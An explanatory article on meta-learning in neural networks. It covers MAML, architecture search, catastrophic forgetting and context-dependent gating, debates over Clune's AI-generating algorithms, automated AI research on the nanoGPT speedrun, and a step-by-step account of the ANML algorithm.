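# Meta-learning a neural network's architecture and context-dependence, and the role of the search space

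## What is learned and what is fixed when a network's design is meta-learned?

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", is a branch of machine learning in which one learning process improves another. An inner process learns a task, such as telling handwritten letters apart. An outer process runs over many such rounds and changes either how the inner process learns or the structure of its network. In neural networks, the outer process can make decisions that engineers have mostly made by hand, such as how many layers a network has, how they connect, and which parts respond to which input. Jeff Clune argued in *AI-GAs* (2019) for handing over as many of these decisions as possible. But a person still has to write the outer process, and doing so fixes the range of designs it can try.

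### Units, weights and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, similar pieces called units. Each unit takes numbers from the units that feed it, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. For a unit with two inputs a₁ and a₂, the output, or activation, is

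σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b),

where σ stands for the activation function. Without σ, stacking units would gain nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives three common choices: the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1; the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1; and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0.

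Units are usually arranged in layers, with each layer feeding the next, and the layers between input and output are called "hidden" layers. A network's architecture is its layers, units and connections, but not the values of its weights, so two networks with the same architecture can compute entirely different things.

Ordinary training adjusts only a network's weights and biases. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, and its gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each weight or bias increased slightly. Backpropagation computes this gradient efficiently, and gradient descent repeatedly uses it to move all the weights and biases a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The engineer chooses the number of layers, the activation function, the loss function and the step size before training begins.

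### An inner loop inside an outer loop

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, an algorithm that learns one of those prior choices, the starting weights, in an outer loop. Engineers normally draw these weights at random. MAML looks for starting weights from which one or a few steps of gradient descent will solve a new task.

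It works on a family of related tasks. Call the starting weights θ. For each task i in a small batch, the inner loop copies θ and takes a gradient step of size α on a handful of examples:

θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ).

MAML then measures the loss of the adapted weights θ′ᵢ on fresh examples from the same task. The outer loop adds up these losses over the batch and moves the starting weights so as to lower the sum:

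θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ).

MAML takes the second gradient with respect to θ, but the losses are computed with the adapted parameters θ′ᵢ, so it has to backpropagate through the inner step. It then discards these adapted copies and carries only the improved starting point into the next round.

In Finn and colleagues' simplest MAML experiment, each task was to reproduce a different sine wave from a few points. Amplitudes ran from 0.1 to 5.0 and phases from 0 to π. The network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and the inner loop took one step of size 0.01 on ten points. After the outer loop had trained the starting weights, the network could adapt to an unseen wave from five points. It could fill in the other half of the input range even when all five points lay in one half. A comparison network trained on all the waves in the ordinary way could not do this, which Finn and colleagues attribute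 to its training tasks often having contradictory outputs for the same input. The MAML starting weights had captured the periodic shape that the tasks shared.

Nothing in that experiment could have produced a third hidden layer, though, or a unit other than a ReLU.

### Two meanings of "meta-learning"

Researchers use the word "meta-learning" inconsistently, as Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues complain at the start of their 2020 survey, *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*. Clune distinguishes two uses that matter here.

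One is architecture search, in which an algorithm proposes, tests and selects architectures. People call this meta-learning because its products are better learners. White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, write the problem in two nested parts: find the architecture a, within a search space A, that minimises

L_val(w\*(a), a), where w\*(a) minimises L_train(w, a).

The inner loop trains the weights w of one candidate network on training data, and the outer loop compares trained candidates on separate validation data. MAML has a similar nesting, but here the outer variable is the network's structure, and the inner loop often trains for a single task.

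The other use is learning to learn in the narrower sense, where the outer loop improves the learning procedure. Clune divides this work into two families. MAML and its relatives keep gradient descent as the inner procedure and learn good initial weights for it. The other family uses recurrent networks, which feed earlier activations back as input. In the standard version, the weights stay fixed during a task, and the network stores what it learns about the task in its changing activations. The outer loop trains the weights so that those activations behave like a learning algorithm.

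*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) describes typical meta-learning as adapting weights or representations while the architecture and the structure of the optimizer stay fixed. So a person may still have chosen the architecture of a network that is described as meta-learned.

### Why networks forget, and what context has to do with it

One structural decision is which parts of a network should act on which input. It matters because a network trained on tasks one after another can lose its earlier skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes the experiment by McCloskey and Cohen that made this failure well known. They trained a network on the 17 sums in which one of the numbers is 1 until it got them all right, then trained it on the sums involving 2. Within five learning trials on the new sums, accuracy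 on the old ones had dropped from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by fifteen trials it was zero.

Networks forget earlier tasks because all tasks share one set of weights. Suppose an output unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A requires an output of 2 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and task B requires 0 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Starting from zero, gradient descent on task A settles at w₁ = w₂ = 1. Training on task B then drives w₁ to 0 but doesn't change w₂, because its input is zero and so it has no effect on the loss. The unit now outputs 1 on task A. Weights of w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2 would have solved both tasks, and alternating between the tasks does find them. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that mixing the data of all tasks also avoids forgetting in full-sized networks, because training can then fit the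 weights to all the tasks jointly. Mixing the data requires keeping the data from earlier tasks.

Catastrophic forgetting also occurs in larger and newer networks. In *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026) trained three networks on four tasks each, in sequence: a small one that imitates robot-arm movements, the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model GPT-2. In all three, the loss on earlier tasks rose as the network trained on later ones. Later training disproportionately changed the weight matrices along directions that earlier learning had altered. Undoing the part of a later change that involved these directions lowered the loss on earlier tasks in 16 of 18 comparisons.

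Forgetting is not inevitable. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) derives conditions under which plain gradient descent forgets arbitrarily little, though for a restricted mathematical setting. Architecture also matters. In *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, Ruiz-Garcia (2022) returned to the sums with 1 and the sums with 2, using a network that adds binary numbers column by column and carries. Training on the second set of sums made the network better at the first. But Ruiz-Garcia built the carrying into the structure by hand, which left 16 parameters to learn, so the result depends on already knowing how addition works.

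A more general remedy is to make the network context-dependent, so that the current input or task determines which units are active and how strongly. ("Context" here does not mean a language model's context window.) Context-dependent gating does this by scaling the activity of units up or down. In the two-weight example, a gate that multiplies x₁ by 0 during task B gives the right answer to B immediately. This leaves no error to correct, so both weights keep the values that work for task A. The gate thus affects both the output (selective activation) and which weights change (selective plasticity).

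Gates can be set by hand. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, the experimenters fixed the connections from task signals to hidden units so that they raised each unit's input in one task and lowered it in the other. ReLU units output 0 when their input is low enough, so the two tasks used different units, and the network no longer forgot the first task when it was trained on the second. The experimenters knew there were two tasks and told the network which one it was facing. Someone without that knowledge would want the network to learn the gates, which Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020) set out to do with the ANML algorithm in *Learning to Continually Learn*.

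### Three levels of choice

Every choice in a meta-learned network is made by the inner loop while learning a task, by the outer loop across tasks or candidates, or by a person when writing the outer loop. This three-level division does not depend on gradient descent. *AutoHebb* (2026), for example, describes networks whose inner loop is a Hebbian rule, which changes a connection according to the joint activity of the units it links. The outer loop tunes everything that stays constant during an episode.

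| Case | Inner loop changes | Outer loop changes | A person fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Weights and biases | (no outer loop) | Architecture, loss, step size |
| MAML on sine waves (Finn and colleagues) | A copy of the weights | Starting weights | Two layers of 40 ReLU units, step size, family of waves |
| Architecture search (White and colleagues) | Weights of each candidate | Architecture, within A | A itself, dataset, training procedure, time budget |
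| *AutoHebb* | Plastic weights | Non-plastic weights, learning rate, decay rate | Form of the Hebbian rule, division into main and control networks |

Hospedales and colleagues note that the inner loop uses the learning strategy set by the outer loop and cannot change it during training. Likewise, the outer loop cannot change the choices in the last column. A choice can belong in a different column in another experiment. Finn and colleagues fixed the inner step size at 0.01 for the sine waves, but they point out that an outer loop could learn it.

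Some of the choices in the last column define the search space, which is the set of designs the search can propose. Others, such as the tasks, the outer loss and the time budget, influence which of those designs it selects. Better data or a longer run can improve the selection but can't add designs to the set. Beaulieu and colleagues favour learned solutions over manual ones, but they accept that researchers must still decide on the search space, including the "materials" from which networks are made.

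The outer loop can only find designs that are in its search space. Suppose it chooses which of three activation functions (sigmoid, tanh or ReLU) to use in a network with one hidden layer, and whether to add a skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. This gives six possible designs. The inner loop trains each one, and the outer loop keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. Running the search for another month would rank these six more reliably, since results vary with the random starting weights, but it would not consider any other design.

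A single hidden unit with a sine activation function would fit the sine waves from the MAML experiment perfectly, with its bias setting the phase and its outgoing weight setting the amplitude. This search cannot find that design because sine is not on its list of activation functions. Adding sine would expand the space to eight designs and allow the search to find it, but a person would have supplied the important idea.

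The limit applies to designs, and a network with a fixed design may still be able to compute many different functions. A ReLU network with enough units can closely approximate a sine wave over a limited range without containing a sine unit. Clune makes the much stronger claim that recurrent networks can in principle encode any learning algorithm, so some functions an engineer would build into the architecture could arise in the weights instead. But a network's ability to represent a solution is no evidence that training will find it.

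According to White and colleagues, a good architecture is easier to find in a small search space with many hand-picked decisions, while a large space built from more primitive parts takes longer to search but makes it possible to find something truly new. The small space is faster to search partly because its designer did some of the work in advance.

Clune expects searches to eventually choose the materials networks are built from. He also wants training tasks to be generated automatically, since researchers using meta-learning would otherwise have to design environments instead of learning algorithms. But a search over materials needs a list of candidates or a rule for making them, and a task generator needs some standard for a good task. An outer loop that designs a network may therefore automate some of the researcher's choices and only move others into the design of the search and the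 task generator.

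## Why expect learned designs to replace hand-made ones?

Clune argues for handing these choices to an outer loop because he expects learned designs to replace the hand-made machinery of learning itself. Learned designs have already overtaken hand-made ones in parts of machine learning. He calls an outer process that would complete this replacement an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA. It would start from something simple and learn by itself how to produce general AI, which for Clune roughly means AI at least as smart as humans.

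An AI-GA would rest on three pillars: meta-learning architectures, meta-learning the learning algorithms, and generating the environments in which the learner trains. Clune called the programme "an all-in bet on meta-learning" in the abstract of a 2019 workshop talk, *How Meta-Learning Could Help Us Accomplish Our Grandest AI Ambitions*. He offers four main reasons for making this bet. They differ in strength and do not all support the same conclusion.

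### From visual features to architectures

Computer vision is the clearest case of learned designs replacing hand-made ones. Until about 2012, researchers wrote the procedures that turned an image's pixel values into useful measurements, called features. HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) divides the image into small cells and measures how strongly the edges in each cell run in each direction. SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) picks out distinctive points and describes their surroundings in a way that changes little when the image is enlarged or rotated. A learning algorithm then learned which combinations of features indicated, say, a pedestrian. After 2012, neural networks with enough data and computation learned the features too. They performed better, and the same approach worked on many vision tasks. Clune sees the same shift in speech recognition, touch and translation.

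He then extends the trend from features to architectures. By 2019, an architecture search had produced the best published result on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark that human designers had worked on intensively for years. Researchers were also starting to automate the choice of hyperparameters, settings such as the step size. In his later lecture slides, *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Clune adds algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

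A list like this contains only the parts that learning has taken over. To know how often learning does better than hand design, we would also need the attempts in which it did worse, which researchers seldom publish. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has the same worry about recent reports of AI contributions to hard optimisation problems. It says that the reporting favours successes and that the contributions are difficult to compare with human effort.

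People also created some important recent designs, including the residual connection (2015), a kind of skip connection, and the transformer (2017), the architecture behind GPT-3 and many later language models. By the time the transformer appeared, algorithms that search over network structures had existed for decades, and large-scale searches over deep networks were under way.

Even in vision, learning took over only part of the design. The networks that replaced HOG and SIFT learned their own features, but people still designed the structure that learned them. In particular, people made the networks convolutional, so that they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image and don't have to learn an object afresh for each place it might appear. It is reasonable to expect learning to take over more of the design, but this could continue for a long time and still leave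 people something to design.

### Finding the parts and fitting them together

Another of Clune's reasons is that the alternative, which he calls the manual path, is difficult. Researchers on this path discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one, and someone then has to combine them. He lists nearly 60 candidate blocks, from convolution and activation functions to planning algorithms and theory of mind, and describes the list as very partial. He observes that most machine learning papers introduce or refine a single block.

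Combining the blocks worries him more. A block may work well with some blocks and badly with others, so testing blocks singly doesn't reveal how they will behave together. The most ambitious combinations he knew of in 2019 had about six to thirteen blocks, and their builders could not test every block's contribution. Combining dozens or hundreds might take a large team many years, in an effort like the Apollo programme, but research culture rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year.

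Sixty blocks form 1,770 pairs. If each block can be present or absent, there are 2⁶⁰ possible systems, or about a billion billion, not counting different versions of a block. An automated search over the same blocks has the same number of candidates, so it has an advantage only if it tests them faster than people can or chooses better which ones to test.

Clune answers that an AI-GA would start from different and fewer building blocks. It might begin with neural networks that contain both ordinary and neuromodulatory units (which control how fast other connections learn), and with populations of agents in many different environments. He concedes that the approach is "not free of building blocks" and presents the smaller number as a hypothesis.

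The manual path might also need fewer building blocks than Clune fears. He acknowledges this, and compares it to physicists sometimes replacing many theoretical devices with one simple framework. He adds that such a unification would vindicate AI-GAs, because a system that learned everything from a few basic principles would resemble an AI-GA. This makes his position hard to refute. But if people wrote down those principles themselves, it would be at least as fair to say that the manual path had succeeded.

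Later systems give some support to the view that a few building blocks can achieve a lot. GPT-3, a transformer released in 2020, acquired a wide range of skills by training on one simple objective, predicting the next piece of text. Game-playing systems from around the time of Clune's paper show that the number of parts can vary a good deal even for problems of similar difficulty. AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, combined many specialised components. OpenAI Five played Dota 2 with one standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, a hand-shaped reward, a designed architecture and well-tuned settings.

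### Evolution as an existence proof

Clune also argues that learning as much as possible is "the only approach that we are certain can work", because it has worked once. Darwinian evolution, which has no understanding of what it makes, began with simple replicators and eventually produced the human brain. A simple outer process can therefore produce general intelligence.

Life on Earth shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but not how likely it is to do so. We can't calculate a success rate from one success, and intelligent observers could only find themselves on a planet where evolution had succeeded. Clune also treats the odds as unknown. One reason he gives for building AI-GAs is that they could show how often intelligence emerges under suitable conditions.

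The amount of computation required is a more practical difficulty. Clune calls the amount that evolution needed "unfathomable". He hopes researchers can identify what made evolution work and reproduce it in an abstract form that needs orders of magnitude less computation. The outer loop could use gradient-based methods instead of an evolutionary algorithm. But he acknowledges that nobody yet knew all the key ingredients, or the best way to abstract them.

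In his later slides, Clune argues that human data can make AI-GAs possible without a "planet-sized computer." One of his examples is Video Pre-Training (2022), which taught a network to play Minecraft. The researchers first trained a model to infer a player's action from the video frames before and after it. They used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a network of roughly 500 million parameters to predict a player's next action from the preceding frames. After further training by reinforcement learning, the network could make diamond tools, which takes a human player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Trial and error from scratch would be very unlikely to find such a long sequence.

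The network could skip most of the trial and error because people had already worked out how to play and had filmed themselves doing it. Evolution had no such recordings, so the more an AI-GA relies on human solutions to save computation, the weaker the evidence from evolution that it will work.

### The bitter lesson

The remaining reason is that search can use growing amounts of computation. Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues from the history of AI that computation keeps getting cheaper and that, in the long run, general methods that exploit it beat methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods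 beat systems that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

According to Sutton, built-in knowledge always helps at first, but later it stops helping and can hold back progress. He recommends building in only "meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity. Clune cites him in support of AI-GAs, which would need an extraordinary amount of computation but could readily use more as it became available.

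The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied within about a week that learning had changed the work people do but had not eliminated it. People had designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears, and making a network learn this for itself would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also assemble and label the training data and choose the architecture and training regime. Brooks thought that networks performed badly where designers had built in too little. For example, one network mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign, which he attributed to a lack of colour constancy, the ability to recognise a surface's colour under different lighting. He added that progress in computer chips was slowing and that their power consumption was a growing problem. A fair comparison, in his view, would count everything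 each method requires, including human ingenuity.

Brooks and Sutton disagree more about which work to count than about the facts. People wrote the search or learning algorithm in every success that Sutton lists, and under his advice they would still write the meta-methods. Clune wants to automate that level too, but the same amount of computation yields much less information there.

In ordinary training, each step yields a gradient with one number for every weight, so a network with a million weights receives a million numbers. An outer loop that trains each candidate design to the end and records only whether it beat the previous best gets at most one bit of information per candidate. If each training run takes a day, a year of consecutive runs yields at most 365 bits. An exact score carries more than one bit, though random variation between runs makes it less precise, and running candidates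 in parallel helps but requires proportionally more hardware. MAML's outer loop gets a full gradient, but Clune lists the memory and computation needed to backpropagate through a whole learning process among the main obstacles to meta-learning.

### Have people invented every learning algorithm?

Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, made this shortage of information part of a broader objection on the forum LessWrong in 2021. He pointed out that people invented, understood and programmed all the well-known learning algorithms, such as convolutional networks and temporal-difference learning (a reinforcement-learning method that corrects earlier predictions using later ones). He therefore expected people to invent the learning algorithm behind general AI too.

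He also suggested that this pattern arises because automated design works best for algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write. A trained image classifier, for example, can run thousands of times a second and contains a great many details about how trucks and other objects look. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a large computer, but they work by a few general principles that people can understand.

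Byrnes guessed that an early general learner would need at least weeks or months to build a common-sense picture of the world. At that pace, programmers would examine each run, form a hypothesis about what was wrong and change the code, rather than wait for an outer loop to improve the learner step by step.

Byrnes also expected that even a successful search would produce a slow algorithm. Recurrent networks may be able to encode any learning algorithm, as Clune says, but a network built to multiply matrices would have to use matrix multiplication to imitate other operations, such as looking something up in memory. Byrnes thought the result could run orders of magnitude slower than a program that used the chip's memory directly.

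One commenter objected that an evolutionary search had already rediscovered temporal-difference learning. Byrnes replied that the researchers had deliberately designed a search space that could express existing algorithms. He calculated that the search had contributed a formula of at most 104 bits, used within probably thousands of lines of human-written code.

Other commenters brought up GPT-3, which can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input without any change to its weights. Nobody wrote the procedure it uses to do this; it emerged from training. Byrnes did not count it, because he doubted that a model could keep building new ideas on top of old ones without changing its weights. A commenter answered that an external memory might be enough. The GPT-3 example seems to contradict the historical claim as Byrnes first put it. The claim is still true if "learning algorithm" means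 one that people understand, but then it is hardly surprising that people designed them all. The dispute over speed remained a matter of judgement, with another commenter expecting the slowdown from a well-chosen architecture to be far less than tenfold.

By the end of the exchange, Byrnes accepted that outer loops would probably help to build general AI by tuning settings and perhaps by choosing how to connect its parts, but he doubted that they would do most of the design.

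In 2025, a machine-discovered reinforcement-learning rule outperformed leading hand-designed ones. Language models have also become a new kind of search strategy, in which they read a training program, propose a change, write the code and test it. One test of this is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible. As of April 2026, METR (2026) counted four recent contributions to the speedrun credited to AI agents.

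Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents working on a version of the contest that counts training steps. They could change only the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the schedules, the starting weights and some hyperparameters. After about 10,000 runs, the better agent needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

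Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* later described a larger experiment, in which 18 models without internet access completed 153 runs. They started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap, and the second-best closed 53.6%. Most of the models found similar ideas, but the stronger ones tested them more carefully and retested old failures whenever the recipe had changed. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run or a bug they had introduced themselves.

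No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques resembled ones already in the literature. This fits Byrnes's view that automated search makes improvements within a human-made framework. But it is a limited test of that view, because the contest was confined to the optimizer and related settings, which left little room for a new kind of learning. Prime Intellect is unsure whether methods found this way would carry over to training large models.

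### Learning everything, or learning what can be scored

Clune's reasons support a weak claim and a much stronger one. The weak claim is that, given enough computation, search will eventually beat hand design on any part of a system that can be scored automatically. The strong claim is that outer loops can learn everything, including the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training tasks, and so produce general AI.

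The history of learned features and architectures supports the weak claim, because in each case there was a score to improve, such as classification accuracy. Sutton's argument about computation does too. A chess program can turn extra computation into better play because it can tell a win from a loss. In the newest results, the system was also given an objective to improve. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) presents early work from Recursive, a company that Clune co-founded. The company's automated system achieved the best results so far on three benchmarks: training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small model quickly, and speeding up the low-level programs that run on graphics chips.

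The difficulty of combining building blocks by hand is a reason to hope the strong claim is true, but it doesn't show that a search would combine them any better. Evolution is the only direct evidence for the strong claim, because it produced intelligence without anyone scoring it on intelligence.

Clune himself explains why scoring learners will not be enough to produce general intelligence. A test of general intelligence cannot guide a search until the learner is already fairly intelligent. Selecting bacteria by their performance on IQ tests, an example he borrows from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, would not produce intelligence. A score can also reward changes that bring a quick improvement and then lead to a dead end. He therefore favours generating an open-ended stream of new tasks. The strong claim then depends on working out what the task generator should be rewarded for, which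 he admits he doesn't know.

The computer scientist Zitong Yang sees a similar gap in current attempts at self-improving AI. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) reports his view that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. If a system cannot determine whether its latest change helped, the self-improvement loop may stop after one round.

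In 2019, Clune thought the AI-GA path was more likely than the manual path to reach general AI first, but he was highly uncertain. In the near to middle term he expected the manual path to produce better systems, just as HOG and SIFT had worked best before 2012. He also accepted that the necessary computation might not arrive in time. He still argued for more funding, because even a 1% to 5% chance of being first would justify a corresponding share of resources.

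He has since sounded more confident. In later slides, he calls AI-GAs "likely to be fastest path to AI". His company's launch announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, makes the same claim about self-improving AI as a path to superintelligence. He was more cautious about timing in July 2026, when he told Schlak there was about a 10% chance of a self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five.

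It may never be clear which path won. Clune expected each to speed up the other and many projects to be hard to classify. The agents in the nanoGPT contest, for example, are language models that learned from human writing, and they search for better ways to train a network whose architecture people designed.

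## How can a network learn which of its parts to use for which input?

Researchers can easily measure forgetting by training a network on many tasks in a row and then testing it on all of them. In ANML ("A Neuromodulated Meta-Learning Algorithm"), Beaulieu and colleagues built a measure of this kind into the outer loop that learns the gate, a second network that turns down the units of the first. The gate imitates neuromodulators, chemicals in the brain that change how readily neurons respond and how readily their connections change.

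ANML took most of its ideas from two earlier methods. One used random gates tied to a task label, and the other used an outer loop to learn features that reduce forgetting.

### Random gates and a task label

Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018), in *Alleviating Catastrophic Forgetting Using Context-Dependent Gating and Synaptic Stabilization*, set their gates at random. They separately picked 80% of the hidden units for each task and multiplied their activity by 0. Those units stayed off whenever the network worked on that task, in both training and testing.

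They tried this on 100 versions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each version rearranged the 784 pixels of every image in its own fixed way, so the network had to learn the digits afresh. An ordinary network with two hidden layers of 2,000 units could correctly classify 98.5% of the digits in any single version. After it learned all 100 in sequence, its average accuracy across them was 19.1%. Random gating raised the average to 61.4%.

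Overlap between the random selections limited how well gating worked. Each task uses 400 of the 2,000 units in a layer, and any two tasks share about 80 of them. By the end of the sequence, a typical unit has been active in 20 tasks. Masse and colleagues therefore added weight stabilisation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The better of two stabilisation methods reached 82.3% accuracy without gating, and both reached 95.4% with gating.

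The combination works well because gating leaves most weights unused in any one task. A weight between the two hidden layers affects a task only if the units at both its ends are on, which is true of 4% of these weights (0.2 × 0.2). Training on later tasks can change the unused weights without disturbing what the network learned from earlier ones.

Smaller networks have less room for random gating. *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) applied it to networks that learn to reproduce physical and mathematical systems, such as the Van der Pol oscillator. With 90% of the units off, each task had about 15 units and shared only about 1.5 of them with any other task, but later training still ruined the model of the oscillator. With 95% off, each task had about 7 units, too few to learn the tasks well in the first place. Random gating also gives every task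 the same number of units, however hard the task is.

A more basic limitation is that someone has to tell the network which task it is facing. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) notes that context-dependent methods often assume the task is known, and that inferring it has proved difficult. The network in *Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022) infers the task using a prototype for each one. On long sequences of rearranged digits, it did much better than random gating alone and slightly worse than random gating with stabilisation, which was given the task labels. But a robot learning in the world may not meet separate tasks, as Beaulieu and colleagues point out, so there may be no label to infer.

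Masse and colleagues also tested Hard Attention to the Task, a method that learns its gates but still needs the task label. Without separate stabilisation, it reached 93.0% accuracy on the 100 versions of MNIST, far higher than random gates alone. Random gates with stabilisation reached 95.8% after the same number of passes through the data.

### Learning features that resist forgetting

*Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning* (Javed and White, 2019) presents online-aware meta-learning (OML). This method divides a network into lower layers that turn an input into features and upper layers that turn the features into a prediction, and it uses no gates. The inner loop takes a gradient step after each example in a stream, changing only the upper layers. The outer loop then measures the loss on a broader sample of the same problem and adjusts the lower layers and the starting weights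 of the upper ones to reduce it.

OML's outer loop rewards quick learning, as MAML's does, but it also penalizes interference between the things the network learns. Javed and White found that the network needed features that stayed fixed while the upper layers learned, because plain MAML, which provides only good starting weights, did poorly on ordered streams.

The main test used Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 images of each character. In one experiment, networks learned 50 new characters one after another. They then recognised 64.7% of the test images with OML features and 21.2% with features from ordinary pretraining.

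The OML features were also sparse. Each image activated 3.8% of them on average, compared with 38% after ordinary pretraining. In the early 1990s, researchers had proposed sparse features as a remedy for forgetting. If few units are active for an input, learning from that input changes few weights, and those weights matter for few other inputs. But methods that reward sparsity directly tend to produce dead units, which never respond to any input. When Javed and White tuned one such method to a similar sparsity, 14% of its units were dead. OML, whose loss contained no term for sparsity, had no dead units. Beaulieu and colleagues conclude that it is better to optimise for the real goal, here learning without forgetting, than for a property that researchers expect to help.

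### Two networks side by side

ANML keeps OML's outer objective but changes the architecture. Two networks receive the same image. In the prediction network, three convolutional layers produce a list of features, and a final layer turns these into a score for each character. The neuromodulatory network has three convolutional layers of its own and outputs one number per feature. A sigmoid keeps each number between 0 and 1, and ANML multiplies each feature by its number. This can weaken a feature or leave it almost unchanged, but it cannot amplify a feature or reverse its sign.

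Unlike the gates of Masse and colleagues, this gate depends on the image itself, so the network needs no task label. The network can also produce a suitable gate for a character it has never seen, perhaps by blending the gates for similar ones. Gradient descent can adjust the gate's values because they vary smoothly, whereas a strict on/off switch would have no slope to follow.

Earlier work on artificial neuromodulation mostly controlled how fast weights change, which Beaulieu and colleagues argue isn't enough. Suppose an agent keeps its chess and cycling skills in separate parts of its network, so that practising one never alters the other. It will still do both badly if both parts send commands to its muscles at the same time. Gating the activity of units deals with this conflict and also controls learning.

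### Why a gate on activity also controls learning

Holla, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning with Sparse Experience Replay for Lifelong Language Learning*, adapted ANML to language tasks and wrote its output as a formula. In simplified notation, it is

y = W(g ∗ h),

where h is the list of features, g is the list of gate values, ∗ multiplies the two lists item by item, and W holds the weights of the final layer. The score for character k is then

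yₖ = Σⱼ Wₖⱼ gⱼ hⱼ.

Each gate value gⱼ scales what feature j contributes to the score. This is selective activation.

To see the effect on learning, let L be the loss and let δₖ = ∂L/∂yₖ be the rate at which the loss changes with score k. The chain rule gives

∂L/∂Wₖⱼ = δₖ gⱼ hⱼ

for the weights of the final layer, and

∂L/∂hⱼ = gⱼ Σₖ δₖ Wₖⱼ

for the signal that backpropagation sends down to feature j. Both expressions contain gⱼ. If the gate nearly closes a feature, the final-layer weights attached to that feature hardly change. The layers below receive their whole training signal through the features, so a nearly closed feature also passes almost nothing down to them. This is selective plasticity, and it needs no mechanism beyond the multiplication.

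For example, a network might have one output and two features, both equal to 1, with weights of 0.5 and gates of 1 and 0.1. The output is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. If the right answer is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, then δ = 0.55 − 1 = −0.45. The gradients for the two weights are −0.45 and −0.045, so the weight whose gate is 1 changes ten times as much as the other. The signals to the layers below are −0.225 and −0.0225, which also differ by a factor of ten. After one step of size 0.5, the weights are 0.725 and 0.5225, and the output rises to about 0.777.

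Another input with the same features but the gates swapped, to 0.1 and 1, also had an output of 0.55 before the update. After the update, its output is 0.1 × 0.725 + 1 × 0.5225 = 0.595, a rise of 0.045. With the first input's gates, its output would have risen by 0.227, so swapping the gates cut the interference by about four-fifths.

In general, when the final layer takes a step of size η on one input, the score for another input, with gates g′ and features h′, changes by

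Δy′ₖ = −η δₖ Σⱼ (gⱼhⱼ)(g′ⱼh′ⱼ).

The sum measures how much the gated features of the two inputs overlap. These features should overlap a lot for two images of the same character, so that learning from one helps with the other, and little for images of different characters. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0, so the gate alone can shrink an overlap but not remove it.

A gate must vary with the input to be useful, because the network could absorb a g that was the same for every input into W and compute the same outputs without a gate. The final layer receives only the products g ∗ h, so a single network that produced the same products directly would protect the final layer just as well. OML's sparse features are an attempt to do this without a gate.

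### The training loop

Beaulieu and colleagues used 963 Omniglot characters for meta-training and kept the other 660 for testing. Ideally, each inner loop would learn hundreds of characters in sequence, and the outer loop would measure how many the network still knew at the end. But backpropagating through thousands of learning steps takes too much memory and gives unstable gradients. ANML instead uses a shortcut from OML, which is to learn one character at a time and check whether this has damaged the network's knowledge of others.

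One outer step goes as follows:

1. Copy the prediction network's starting weights and choose one character.
2. In the copy, replace the final-layer weights that lead to this character's output with random values.
3. Run the inner loop, which takes 20 gradient steps on images of this character. The neuromodulatory network gates every forward pass, but its own weights stay fixed.
4. Measure the loss of the updated copy on the 20 images of this character and on a "remember set" of 64 images drawn at random from all 963 characters. This is the meta-loss.
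5. Backpropagate the meta-loss through the 20 inner steps. Use the resulting gradients to adjust the neuromodulatory network and the prediction network's starting weights, then discard the copy.

The outer loop repeats this 20,000 times, so each character gets its turn about 21 times.

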